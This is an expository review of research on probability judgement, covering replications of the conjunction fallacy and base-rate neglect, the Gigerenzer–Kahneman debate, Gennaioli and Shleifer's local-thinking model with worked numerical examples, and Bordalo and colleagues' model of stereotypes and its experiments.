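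| Description | One other group | No other group | Five other groups | Replication, no other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments and Hertwig's in the second. Kahneman said the second result was a complete surprise. He suggested afterwards that people who see a single description read it more analytically and notice what "and are" implies. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error. He also pointed out that the comparison groups in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for feminist bank tellers.

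The replication counts against both explanations. When no other group was shown, "and are" produced as large an error as "and", about half a standard deviation in each case. So the ambiguity of "and" probably explains little, and Kahneman's idea about analytic reading seems to explain a result that doesn't hold up in a larger sample.

Both teams also used a second sketch, of James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and asked how many people like him were Republicans and how many were Republicans and artists. The error was much less reliable with James. It did not appear in the first experiment, appeared only with "and" in the second, and appeared with both phrases in the third. Chandrashekar and colleagues found no sign of it.

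Mellers and colleagues suspected that the James sketch made the error less likely because people's estimates for artists and Republicans were fairly close together. The later results fit this well. Across the eight tests (two sketches in each of four experiments), the wording "and are" produced the error in the four where the estimates for the two components differed by more than 33 points, and in none of the four where they differed by less than 27. Eight tests are few, and such a pattern is easy to find after the fact. But the psychologists Yates and Carlson had already proposed in 1986 that the error is most common when one component seems very likely and the other very unlikely.

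### Do people really neglect base rates?

In the original engineers and lawyers experiment, participants were only told that the descriptions had been drawn at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) found that participants used the base rates more when they drew the descriptions themselves. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) presents this as an example of an apparently stable error that disappears when the experimenter respects the distinctions in probability theory. Jonathan Koehler's 1996 review concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent, and that the extent depends on the task.

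Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that the error was smaller but still present. In the 1988 data, the answers for all six informative descriptions departed from Bayes' rule in the direction of resemblance, by 6.6% to 15.5%. Other researchers who used the same design found substantially larger departures. People also gave base rates too little weight in experiments where they watched numbered balls come out of a bingo cage. They use base rates more if they read them after the description, if the base rates change from one trial to the next, or if the experimenter encourages them to think like statisticians. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them, which is a milder claim than their 1973 paper suggested and is close to Koehler's.

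Gigerenzer also argued that people do better when they learn frequencies from experience, and Lejarraga and Hertwig have since made a similar point about the whole field. But experience is not always enough. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from their symptoms and learned the right answer after each one. A quarter of the patients had a rare disease and the rest had a common one. If a symptom is twice as frequent with the rare disease, a patient with that symptom still has only a 40% chance of having the rare disease, because three times as many patients have the common one. Even after 250 patients, the participants answered as if the two diseases were equally common, which would make the chance 67%.

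### The exchange of 1996

A disagreement about what counts as an error lay behind the dispute over data. Frequentist statisticians apply probability only to events that can be repeated many times. In their view, there is no correct probability that Linda is a bank teller, so participants cannot get it wrong. Gigerenzer concluded that psychologists should not treat one contested school of statistics as the standard of sound reasoning.

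Kahneman and Tversky answered that this objection applies to very little of their work. Of the 12 biases in their 1974 article, only two concerned the probability of single events. The others included errors about quantities that can be measured or calculated, such as how much samples vary. They also complained that Gigerenzer had misrepresented them by saying that their heuristics did not depend on how a problem is worded. They had already shown that people make fewer conjunction errors when a problem is stated in counts.

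They had the stronger argument on this point. The die game and the hospital problem involve repeatable events with known probabilities, and people still get both problems wrong.

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that he had never simply claimed that counts make every illusion disappear. He complained that vague heuristics "explain everything and nothing" and wanted models that predict when people's judgements will be accurate. He has since added that researchers had to write simple heuristics down as exact procedures before they could discover that these heuristics sometimes predict better than complex statistical methods.

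Kahneman and Tversky thought this missed the point, because experimenters can measure representativeness without defining it, just as they study loudness without a theory of what people mean by "loud". They also thought Gigerenzer had largely ignored their most direct evidence, which was the close match between rankings by resemblance and rankings by probability.

The matching rankings are hard to explain away, and the work on wording and counts has not done so. But the adversarial collaboration made Gigerenzer's complaint stronger than it was in 1996. Kahneman, who knew the heuristic as well as anyone, could not predict when "and are" would produce the error. Representativeness predicts the direction of the error in a given problem fairly well, but not whether changing the problem will remove the error.

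### Modern replications

The experiments on samples have held up best. In a preregistered study, whose methods and analyses were fixed before data collection, 623 people recruited online answered nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 article, and eight of the nine results replicated. These problems are mostly about births, heights and other random samples, so the criticisms of Linda's sketch do not apply to them. A successful replication confirms what people answer but not why, so it does not resolve the doubts that Leong and colleagues raised about the explanation for the birth-order result.

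There is plenty of evidence that the conjunction fallacy occurs, but little about its size. *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (Veloz and Sobetska, 2024) reviewed 4,080 articles that cited the 1983 paper up to 2016. Of these, 272 included experiments on probability estimates, and only 37 reported the estimates for both components and for the conjunction. Most authors reported only the percentage of people who made the error. Almost none of the reported estimates concerned events with a probability below 0.1, so researchers know little about how people judge conjunctions of very unlikely events.

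The newest experiments use a task with no sketch and no ambiguous job title. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag with two blue chips and eight red ones. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with eight blue chips and two red ones. The single player has a 20% chance of winning and the team has a 16% chance. In a 2005 study, 29% of adults picked the team. Only 9% picked the team when the single player had the bag with eight blue chips.

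Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave adults both this game and problems like Linda's. In all three of their studies, with 82, 130 and 76 adults, people who made more errors in the game also made more errors about people. That would be surprising if the errors about people came only from the meaning of "probable". But the two errors do not behave identically. Thinking aloud reduced the errors about people and not those in the game, which suggests that they have only part of their cause in common. (Hertwig and Gigerenzer had found that thinking aloud alone made almost no difference to Linda, so this result needs repeating.)

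Neglect of sample size and partial neglect of base rates are therefore findings that a theory can safely set out to explain. The conjunction fallacy is also real, but the famous figure of 85% comes from one character sketch and one way of asking the question. The fallacy becomes less frequent by a third or more when people bet or read a clearer statement, and it falls much further when they count both groups side by side. It returns in the Linda problem when people see only one of the two groups.

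## How does the local-thinking model turn limited recall into biased probabilities?

Most questions about probability leave some details unspecified. Someone who asks whether Linda is a bank teller might describe her past but not her current beliefs, so a complete answer would cover both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2010) suggest in *What Comes to Mind* that people instead fill in the missing detail automatically, much as they do with an ambiguous drawing. They then answer as though the version that came to mind were the only one.

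A *scenario* is one way of filling in the missing details, and a *local thinker* is a person who considers only some of the scenarios that fit the question. Local thinkers can do the arithmetic and know everything needed for the right answer, but they don't bring all of that knowledge to mind. In several earlier economic models, people instead interpret data using a mistaken theory of how the data arise.

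### The candidate and the hot dog

In 1972 Senator George McGovern was courting Jewish voters in the New York primary. At a hot dog stand in Queens, he asked for a kosher hot dog and a glass of milk. Jewish dietary law forbids combining meat with milk, so the order showed that he did not know these voters' customs. How much should such a blunder lower a voter's opinion of a candidate's qualifications for office?

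Gennaioli and Shleifer compare it with a more serious blunder, in which a candidate tells a Jewish audience that Israel was the aggressor in the 1967 war. The voter initially gives the candidate a 50% chance of being qualified. The table shows their invented numbers as counts per 1,000 candidates who make each blunder. "Familiar" means familiar with Jewish concerns.

| Type of candidate | Calls Israel the aggressor | Orders milk with a hot dog |
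|---|---|---|
| Qualified, familiar | 150 | 24 |
| Qualified, unfamiliar | 25 | 430 |
| Unqualified, familiar | 25 | 26 |
| Unqualified, unfamiliar | 800 | 520 |

A voter who considers all four types gets the correct probability that the candidate is qualified by adding the first two rows, which gives 0.175 after the remark about Israel and 0.454 after the hot dog. The remark is strong evidence against the candidate, but the hot dog is almost irrelevant, because 95% of both the qualified and the unqualified candidates who order one with milk are unfamiliar with Jewish concerns.

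The model assumes that a local thinker remembers only the most distinctive type of qualified candidate and the most distinctive type of unqualified candidate. After the remark about Israel, 150 of the 175 familiar candidates are qualified (86%), compared with 25 of the 825 unfamiliar ones (3%). The voter therefore pictures a qualified candidate as familiar and an unqualified one as unfamiliar. The voter compares the 150 familiar, qualified candidates with the 800 unfamiliar, unqualified ones and estimates the probability that a candidate is qualified as 150/950, or 0.158, which is close to the correct 0.175.

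After the hot dog, 24 of the 50 familiar candidates are qualified (48%), compared with 430 of the 950 unfamiliar ones (45%). Familiar candidates are now only slightly more likely to be qualified, but that is enough for the same two types to come to mind. The voter compares the 24 familiar, qualified candidates with the 520 unfamiliar, unqualified ones and answers 24/544, or 0.044. The correct answer is 454/1,000, or 0.454, about ten times as high.

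Almost all of this error comes from forgetting the 430 candidates who are qualified but unfamiliar with Jewish concerns, including the dietary rule. If the voter remembered them too, the answer would rise to 0.466. The voter also forgets 26 unqualified candidates who are familiar with these concerns, but they are too few to change the answer much.

The error arises because the voter remembers the distinctive type of qualified candidate, which is rare. Remembering only one type from each group is not enough to cause it. A voter who remembered the most common types of qualified and unqualified candidate would compare 430 with 520 and answer 0.453, which is almost exactly right.

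Gennaioli and Shleifer connect this with attribute substitution, Kahneman and Frederick's idea that people answer an easier question instead of a hard one. The voter seems to have replaced "Is this candidate qualified?" with "Does this candidate know about people like me?" In the model, this happens because the two people the voter has in mind differ in both respects, not because the voter decides to switch questions.

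### Which scenarios come to mind?

The general model describes the world with a set of dimensions, such as whether a candidate is qualified and whether the candidate is familiar with Jewish concerns. The person's memory contains the correct probability of every combination of values on these dimensions. A hypothesis *h* fixes some of the dimensions, and the data *d* fix others. A scenario *s* fixes the rest, so *h*, *d* and *s* together specify a single combination.

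The model assumes that a person recalls at most *b* scenarios for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis has *b* scenarios or fewer, the person recalls all of them. In most of the worked examples, *b* is 1.

The other assumption determines the order in which scenarios come to mind. They do so in order of how well they predict the hypothesis:

P(h | s, d) = P(h, s, d) / [P(h, s, d) + P(not h, s, d)]

The vertical bar means "given". Gennaioli and Shleifer call this quantity the scenario's representativeness. They call the combination of the hypothesis, the data and the most representative scenario the *stereotype*.

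The person then judges the probability of a hypothesis by adding up the probabilities of what came to mind:

judged P(h | d) = (total probability of what the person recalls for h) / (total probability of what the person recalls for all the hypotheses)

A person who recalls every scenario gets the same answer as Bayes' rule.

The recall rule is a version of diagnosticity, as Tversky and Kahneman defined it in 1983. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows the connection:

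P(h | s, d) / P(not h | s, d) = [P(h | d) / P(not h | d)] × [P(s | h, d) / P(s | not h, d)]

The first bracket is the same for every scenario, so the order of recall depends only on the second, which is how much more common the scenario is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In the hot dog example, 5.3% of the qualified candidates and 4.8% of the unqualified ones are familiar with Jewish concerns. This small difference is enough for that 5.3% to represent all the qualified candidates.

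Because only the order matters, a very small change in the facts can reverse the answer. Suppose two of the 24 familiar qualified candidates were unqualified instead. Familiarity would then be slightly more common among unqualified candidates than among qualified ones, so the voter would picture a qualified candidate as unfamiliar and an unqualified one as familiar. The voter would compare 430 unfamiliar qualified candidates with 28 familiar unqualified ones, and the judged probability that a candidate is qualified would jump from 0.044 to 0.94, although the correct probability would only fall from 0.454 to 0.452.

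Real voters are unlikely to behave like this. Gennaioli and Shleifer say their main results would also hold if people gave some scenarios too little weight instead of forgetting them entirely, which would make such jumps smaller. The sharp cut-off is therefore best understood as a simplification, and the exact numbers in the examples are not forecasts.

### How large can the error be?

When one scenario comes to mind for each of two hypotheses, the judged odds are the correct odds multiplied by a distortion:

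judged odds of h₁ against h₂ = correct odds × [P(s₁ | h₁, d) / P(s₂ | h₂, d)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the stereotypes of h₁ and h₂, the scenarios that come to mind for each. The numerator in the bracket is the share of h₁'s probability that s₁ accounts for, and the denominator is the share of h₂'s probability that s₂ accounts for. If the two shares are equal, the judgment is exactly right, even if both shares are small.

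In the Israel example, the stereotypes account for 86% of the qualified candidates and 97% of the unqualified ones, so the voter's odds are about 0.88 times the correct odds. In the hot dog example, the shares are 5.3% and 95%, so the voter's odds are about one-eighteenth of the correct odds.

Proposition 1 in the paper shows when such large errors are possible. It covers two hypotheses, one of which must be true, with the same *M* possible scenarios. Since P(h₂ | s, d) = 1 − P(h₁ | s, d), the scenario most representative of one hypothesis is the least representative of the other. The two stereotypes therefore differ as much as possible, even if most members of the two groups are alike.

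Suppose we rank the scenarios by how representative they are of h₁, and their likelihoods under both hypotheses fall as we go down the list. The most representative scenario for h₁ is then also the most likely one under both hypotheses. When *b* is smaller than *M*, the person recalls it only for h₁, because recall for h₂ starts from the bottom of the list. The person therefore overestimates the odds of h₁, and there is no upper limit to the error. In the hot dog example, most candidates of both kinds are unfamiliar with Jewish concerns, but the voter thinks of that scenario only for the unqualified ones. If hardly any candidates of either kind were familiar, but familiarity was still weak evidence of being qualified, the voter would be almost certain that the candidate was unqualified, although the correct probability would still be near one half.

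If the likelihoods fall under h₁ but rise under h₂, each hypothesis has a stereotype that is also its most likely scenario. The judged odds can then be wrong by a factor of at most *M*/*b*. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, but one has a single form and the other has four equally common forms. Someone who recalls one form of each counts all of the first hypothesis but only a quarter of the second, and so gives the first a probability of 80% instead of 50%. Someone who can recall up to two forms of each would say 67%. The model implies that people underestimate hypotheses that can come true in many ways. This is also how it explains the neglect of vague categories such as "other causes".

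### News that removes a stereotype

Proposition 2 describes how a local thinker who recalls one scenario per hypothesis responds to new data. If the data *d* are fully compatible with the scenarios already in mind (s₁ and s₂ both lie inside *d*), the stereotypes and the judged probability stay the same. The person therefore underreacts when the data are informative.

The hot dog voter can underreact in the same way. Suppose reliable news ruled out all 430 qualified candidates who are unfamiliar with Jewish concerns. The correct probability that the candidate is qualified would fall from 0.454 to 0.042. The voter's estimate would stay at 0.044, because the voter had never thought of those 430 candidates.

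If the data *d* rule out a scenario that the person has in mind, the person must picture the hypothesis using a different scenario. Gennaioli and Shleifer describe this as data "destroying" a stereotype. If the replacement is much rarer than the original, the person may overreact to the data, even when they carry no information about the hypothesis.

A job talk at a university illustrates the model. Of 1,000 candidates, 500 are of high quality and 500 are of low quality. Articulate candidates nearly always give good talks and inarticulate ones nearly always give bad talks, but being articulate has almost nothing to do with quality. Before the talk, the local thinker pictures a strong candidate as someone articulate who gives a good talk, and a weak candidate as someone inarticulate who gives a bad one. There are 250 candidates of each kind, so the local thinker correctly judges the odds that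 a candidate is strong to be even.

Then the candidate gives a good talk. The picture of the strong candidate stays the same, but the picture of the weak candidate changes to an inarticulate person who gave a good talk. Only five candidates fit that description, so the judged odds jump to 50 to 1 in favour of high quality. The correct odds are 255 to 245, or about 1.04 to 1. A bad talk would produce judged odds of 50 to 1 in favour of low quality.

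This resembles an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read about a student teacher's performance in one practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although a single lesson is weak evidence about a career. The job talk example uses deliberately extreme numbers, so it shows that the model can produce this error, but not how large the error should be in practice.

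### Linda as a local thinker pictures her

To apply the model to Linda, Gennaioli and Shleifer imagine a population of bank tellers and social workers. Some were activists in college, and some are now feminists. The table shows their invented proportions as counts, with 60 people in each job.

| | Activist, feminist | Activist, not feminist | Not activist, feminist | Not activist, not feminist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
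| Bank tellers | 10 | 5 | 9 | 36 |
| Social workers | 36 | 4 | 10 | 10 |

In both jobs, most former activists are feminists. Social workers are also more likely to be feminists than bank tellers with the same background.

People read that Linda was an activist, so only the first two columns apply to her. Of the nine former activists who are not feminists, five are bank tellers (56%). Of the 46 who are feminists, only ten are bank tellers (22%). Former activists who are not feminists are therefore more likely to be bank tellers, so a local thinker who recalls only one scenario pictures a bank teller as someone who is not a feminist. The phrase "feminist bank teller" already specifies both her job and that she is a feminist, so the local thinker pictures her correctly.

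The local thinker then compares the five non-feminist bank tellers with the ten feminist ones and judges the odds of "bank teller" against "feminist bank teller" to be 1 to 2. The correct odds are 15 to 10, or 3 to 2, because "bank teller" includes all 15 former activists who work as bank tellers, feminist or not. The local thinker makes this error, the conjunction fallacy, by forgetting the feminist bank tellers when judging "bank teller", even though they are the other option.

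Without the description, the person also has to fill in the woman's background. The stereotypical bank teller is now someone who was not an activist and is not a feminist, and there are 36 such people. The stereotypical feminist bank teller is a former activist, and there are ten of them. The judged odds are therefore 36 to 10 in favour of "bank teller", so there is no fallacy. The correct odds are slightly lower, at 60 to 19. Tversky and Kahneman likewise found that almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule when they left out the description.

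Proposition 3 states the general condition. Suppose that a person who recalls one scenario per hypothesis judges h₁ and "h₁ and h₂" side by side. The person commits the fallacy if what comes to mind for the conjunction is at least as probable as what comes to mind for h₁ alone:

P(s₁₂, h₁, h₂) ≥ P(s₁, h₁)

Here s₁₂ is the scenario the person pictures for the conjunction. This can happen only if s₁ is not the most likely scenario for h₁. Every scenario in which "h₁ and h₂" is true is also one in which h₁ is true, so if s₁ were the most likely scenario for h₁, no scenario for the conjunction could be more likely.

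The fallacy can therefore be produced by taking a group that people picture by a rare type and adding a detail that most of its members actually have. Under the model, for example, the hot dog voter would judge a candidate about 18 times as likely to be "qualified and unfamiliar with Jewish concerns" as to be "qualified" (430 compared with 24).

The local-thinking model also helps explain why people in a study reported by Kahneman and Frederick estimated fewer murders per year in Michigan than in Detroit, the state's most violent large city. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that "Michigan" brings to mind somewhere rural and peaceful, so people forget that the state includes Detroit.

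### Is this the right explanation of the conjunction fallacy?

A simpler theory could also account for how people judge Linda. They may confuse the probability of the hypothesis given the data with the probability of the data given the hypothesis. In the table, 15 of the 60 bank tellers were activists (25%), compared with 10 of the 19 feminist bank tellers (53%). Someone who confused the two probabilities would therefore rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", even if they recalled everyone in the table.

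Gennaioli and Shleifer answer with the Borg problem, in which most people thought Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. Participants knew that Borg had reached the final. The probability of that is 100% whatever the score in the final, so the simpler theory predicts that people should judge the two outcomes equally likely.

Local thinking predicts a conjunction fallacy in judgments about Borg's tennis matches. Borg played 16 Grand Slam finals between 1974 and 1981. He lost the first set in seven of them and won four of those seven matches. Losing the first set was more common in the finals he lost (three out of five) than in the finals he won (four out of 11). A local thinker therefore pictures "loses the first set" as a match that Borg goes on to lose. Comparing the three matches of that kind with the four comebacks, the local thinker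 judges "loses the first set but wins the match" more likely than "loses the first set", by odds of 4 to 3. This example is a better test than the Linda problem because it uses real numbers.

The flood problem also counts against the simpler theory, because participants received no data about a particular case. People gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. According to Gennaioli and Shleifer, "flood" brings a storm to mind, and people remember earthquakes only when the question mentions them.

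This explanation is less convincing than the one for Borg. By the condition in Proposition 3, forgetting the earthquakes produces the error only if people believe that California earthquakes are more likely than the storms they picture to cause deadly floods. People may believe this, but nobody had measured whether they do. They may instead have found the earthquake story easier to imagine, or more coherent.

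For Linda, the model is also hard to tell apart from one of the critics' explanations. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued that many people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". A person who reads it this way compares the same two groups as a local thinker, five people with ten, and gives the same answer. The critics consider this a reasonable reading of the sentence, whereas a local thinker has forgotten some of the people it covers. Adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" should reduce errors on either account, since it clarifies the sentence and reminds people of the missing group.

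Having separate people judge each statement helps to distinguish the two accounts. If nobody mentions feminism, people have no obvious reason to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, but a stereotype of bank tellers could still come to mind. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable in this version, which favours local thinking over this criticism.

The other difficulty is that people commit the fallacy even when they have no stereotype to draw on. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) cites an experiment by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which participants often committed it when answering questions about imaginary aliens. They could not have had memories of which aliens were distinctive, so local thinking can be at most one of the causes.

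### How much of the base rate do people neglect?

The same table also shows a form of base-rate neglect. After reading Linda's description, a local thinker pictures a bank teller as a non-feminist and a social worker as a feminist. The person therefore compares 5 for non-feminist bank tellers with 36 for feminist social workers, and judges the chance that Linda is a bank teller rather than a social worker to be about 12%. Counting all bank tellers and all social workers, the comparison is 15 with 40, and the correct chance is 27%.

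With τ for the share of bank tellers in the population and σ for the share of social workers, the judged odds are:

(10/27) × (3/8) × (τ/σ)

The last two factors are the correct odds. The first is the distortion, which arises because the stereotypes cover one-third of the activist bank tellers and nine-tenths of the activist social workers. Before the description there is no distortion, because 36 people come to mind for each job and the judged odds are exactly τ/σ. Gennaioli and Shleifer describe the distortion as underweighting the base rate by a factor of 10/27.

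Base-rate neglect is narrower here than it sounds. The local thinker's odds that someone is a bank teller are too low, but they still respond fully to any change in the base rate. If the number of bank tellers doubled, both the correct odds and the local thinker's odds would double.

The local-thinking model can explain why people who read about Jack in the engineers and lawyers experiment overestimate the chance that he is an engineer, but not why the share of engineers made so little difference to their answers. Raising that share from 30% to 70% should have multiplied the odds that he is an engineer by about 5.44. A local thinker's odds would rise by the same factor, because the distortion depends on the description and the stereotypes, not on how many engineers there are. The participants' average answers correspond to a factor of only about 1.2. Gennaioli and Shleifer treat this experiment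 as parallel to the Linda problem, but the parallel holds only for the overestimate.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the probabilities in a person's memory are correct. Gennaioli and Shleifer acknowledge that real memory does not work this way, since people may more readily recall things they experienced more intensely. The assumption isolates the effect of selective recall, but errors in what people have learned have to be added separately.

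The model also takes the dimensions as given. In the hot dog example, the voter considers whether candidates are familiar with Jewish concerns. If the voter had not thought about familiarity, each hypothesis would have had only one scenario, and the voter would have given the correct answer, 0.454. Gennaioli and Shleifer suggest that familiarity may come to mind because the blunder is so informative about it. They leave how people choose dimensions to future research.

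The order of recall is another assumption, based on Tversky and Kahneman's account of diagnosticity rather than on memory experiments. Later work tries to derive this order. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) starts from similarity and interference between memories, and *Associative learning and representativeness* (Kahana, Paron and Wachter, 2025) uses a theory of how people recognise that two things belong together.

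These choices matter for Gigerenzer's complaint that the original heuristics could fit almost any result. The model improves on them because it gives a definite answer once a researcher has specified the probabilities, the dimensions and the number of scenarios that people recall. But the 2010 paper contained no new experiments, and Gennaioli and Shleifer chose the probabilities themselves for most of its examples. A convincing test would have to measure or control what people know before asking them to judge.

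### The taxicab and the medical test

Gennaioli and Shleifer acknowledge that the model cannot directly reproduce two of the best-known examples of base-rate neglect. In one, 85% of the taxicabs in a city are Green and 15% are Blue. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night, and a witness who correctly identifies each colour 80% of the time says that it was Blue. For every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly identify 12 Blue cabs and mistake 17 Green cabs for Blue. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 12/29, or 0.41. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that the most common answer is 0.80.

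In the other, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test detects every real case, testing 1,000 people will produce about one true positive and 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Casscells and colleagues put this question to 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School. Almost half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the correct answer.

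The model fails here because these problems have no missing details. Once the witness has said "Blue", the cab can be Blue in only one way (the witness was right) and Green in only one way (the witness was wrong). A local thinker who can recall just one scenario per hypothesis therefore leaves nothing out, compares 12 with 17, and gives the correct answer. A local thinker would also answer the medical test and green ball problems correctly, although many real participants got the green ball problem wrong.

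In the 2010 model, people always compare the hypothesis with at least one version of the alternative, and give that version its correct probability. They leave out the other ways in which each hypothesis could be true, such as a qualified candidate who doesn't know the dietary rule. Someone who answers 0.80 in the taxicab problem makes a different mistake by ignoring how many Green cabs there are for the witness to misidentify.

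Tversky and Kahneman did not think representativeness could easily explain these answers either. They proposed that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause. When they told people that the two companies were about the same size but Green cabs were involved in 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The new wording suggests that Green drivers are careless, which makes it easier to believe that a Green cab caused this accident too. Both versions put the same numbers into Bayes' rule, so the 2010 model gives 0.41 for each.

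Gennaioli and Shleifer left open the possibility that another form of local thinking might explain people's answers to the taxicab problem, but said researchers would first need to know more about how recall works. They later returned to the problem with Bordalo and colleagues in *How People Use Statistics*, and explained the answers by which features of the problem people pay attention to.

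## Why do people picture a group by its distinctive members?

The 2010 model describes how people decide which group someone belongs to, such as whether a candidate is qualified. People also do the reverse, using someone's group to predict what that person is like. Many people picture the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are, and Floridians as elderly, although only about 17% are 65 or over. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, attribute both images to selective recall, in which a group's most distinctive members come to mind first.

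A *type* is any value that the members of a group can have, such as a hair colour or an age bracket. Representativeness again means diagnosticity, here in the form of a ratio:

representativeness of type t = P(t | group) / P(t | comparison group)

In an earlier draft of the paper, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015) compare the ages of Floridians with those of all Americans. The largest age bracket in Florida is 19 to 44, which includes 31.6% of Floridians and 33.4% of Americans, a ratio of 0.95. People aged 65 and over make up 17.3% of Floridians and 13.5% of Americans, a ratio of 1.28. This is the highest ratio of any bracket, so "Florida" brings old people to mind.

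Bordalo and colleagues suggest several ways in which this could distort beliefs. In the most convenient one, a person multiplies the true share of each type by its ratio raised to a power θ (theta), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

believed P(t | group) = P(t | group) × [P(t | group) / P(t | comparison group)]^θ / Z

Here Z is the sum of the products for all the types. If θ is 0, beliefs are correct. The higher θ is, the more weight people give to distinctive types. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to Florida.

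| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 23.9% | 26.6% | 0.90 | 21.3% | 18.5% |
| 19–44 | 31.6% | 33.4% | 0.95 | 29.6% | 27.2% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.5% | 1.02 | 27.2% | 26.9% |
| 65+ | 17.3% | 13.5% | 1.28 | 21.9% | 27.3% |

With θ at 2, the smallest age group in Florida narrowly becomes the largest in people's minds. The 2010 recall rule, which keeps only the most distinctive types, has a stronger effect. Someone who recalled only the two most distinctive age groups would believe that 39% of Floridians are 65 or over.

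A simpler explanation, that people confuse the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish, implies that they would underestimate how many of the Irish have red hair. The second share is very low because Ireland has such a small part of the world's population.

### A kernel of truth

In the Florida table, the ratio rises with each age bracket. Bordalo and colleagues prove that whenever ratios rise steadily like this, people overestimate the average of the group with the higher values and underestimate the average of the other group. People are right that Floridians are older than other Americans, but they overestimate the gap. Social psychologists say such a belief has a *kernel of truth*. When two groups have the same average, people can also exaggerate a difference in spread. They may, for instance, picture immigrants as either unskilled or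 very highly skilled.

Beliefs with a kernel of truth can still be very inaccurate, particularly when two groups have the same common types. As in the 2010 model, no type can be the most representative of both groups, so if they share the same most common type, the stereotype of at least one group must be a less common type. This problem disappears when the groups are very different. For example, most Swedes are blond and most Europeans are dark-haired, so each group's most distinctive hair colour is also its most common.

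Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues give an example in the online appendix to *Stereotypes*, using a 2012 Gallup poll on human origins.

| | God created humans in their present form | Humans evolved, guided by God | Humans evolved without God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Democrats | 41% | 32% | 19% |

Creationism is the most common view in both parties. It is also the most distinctive view of Republicans, so someone who pictures a Republican as a creationist will be right more often than not. The most distinctive view of Democrats is that humans evolved without God, which is almost four times as common among them as among Republicans. But someone who pictures a Democrat this way will be right only 19% of the time. Among Democrats who chose one of the three answers, 21% hold this view, and with θ at 1, the formula raises the believed share to 54%.

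That error is far larger than the one for Florida, even though the two parties differ more than Florida and the United States do. The size of the error therefore depends on more than how similar the groups are. If two groups were almost identical, every ratio would be close to 1 and the θ formula would hardly change anyone's beliefs. The formula produces large errors when the groups have the same common types but one has several times as many members of some rare type. A tiny difference between groups can cause a huge error only under a strict cut-off like the 2010 rule.

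### Same girls, different boys

The model implies that people's beliefs about a group should change when the comparison group changes, even if the group itself stays the same. The Irish, for example, stand out for their red hair when compared with other Europeans, but for being Catholic when compared with the Scots, who have about as many redheads.

To test this, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys, all in coloured T-shirts. Participants had 15 seconds to look, too little time to memorise the colours. After a few unrelated questions, they estimated how many shirts of each colour they had seen, and they earned more for accurate answers.

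In the control condition, 13 girls wore purple and 12 wore green, and so did the boys. In the other condition the girls were the same, but the 12 boys in green now wore blue. Green had become distinctive of girls and blue of boys, although purple was still the most common colour in both groups. (The colours swapped roles from one participant to another, in case some were more memorable.)

The share of answers that named the less common colour as the most common rose from 35% in the control condition to 46% in the second condition. On average, people in the control condition thought they had seen 0.54 more shirts in the more common colour than in the other, while people in the second condition thought they had seen 0.72 fewer. In both conditions, there was actually one more shirt in the more common colour.

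The result is less secure than these figures suggest. Bordalo and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind, and the results varied considerably. When the types had no natural order, as with colours, five of six samples showed an effect in the predicted direction. In the pooled data from all 741 participants, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to make the mistake when the less common type was distinctive. When the types had an order, only three of five samples showed an effect in the predicted direction, and the pooled effect was not significant at the usual 5% level.

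### What people think liberals and conservatives believe

Outside the laboratory, Bordalo and colleagues used two surveys of Americans' political views. In one, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered questions on 45 moral issues. Some gave their own position, and others guessed that of a typical liberal or conservative. In the other, the American National Election Survey, more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 said where they and the two parties stood. The researchers used ten issues from this survey, each asked about in several years.

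People exaggerated the difference between liberals and conservatives in 109 of the 111 comparisons. On average they overstated it by 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. Some of this may come from the election survey, which asked about the parties' positions, while the true figures came from ordinary liberals and conservatives. A party can be more extreme than the people who support it. But the exaggeration was slightly larger in the moral survey (0.66 points), which asked about typical people.

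The size of the error varied between issues roughly as the model implies. Guesses about conservatives' average answer were off by only 0.09 points on whether it can ever be right to kill a human being, where their most common answer was also their most distinctive one. The guesses were off by 1.06 points on whether it matters morally that someone cared for the weak. The distinctive conservative answers to that question were that it matters slightly or not at all, but few conservatives gave them.

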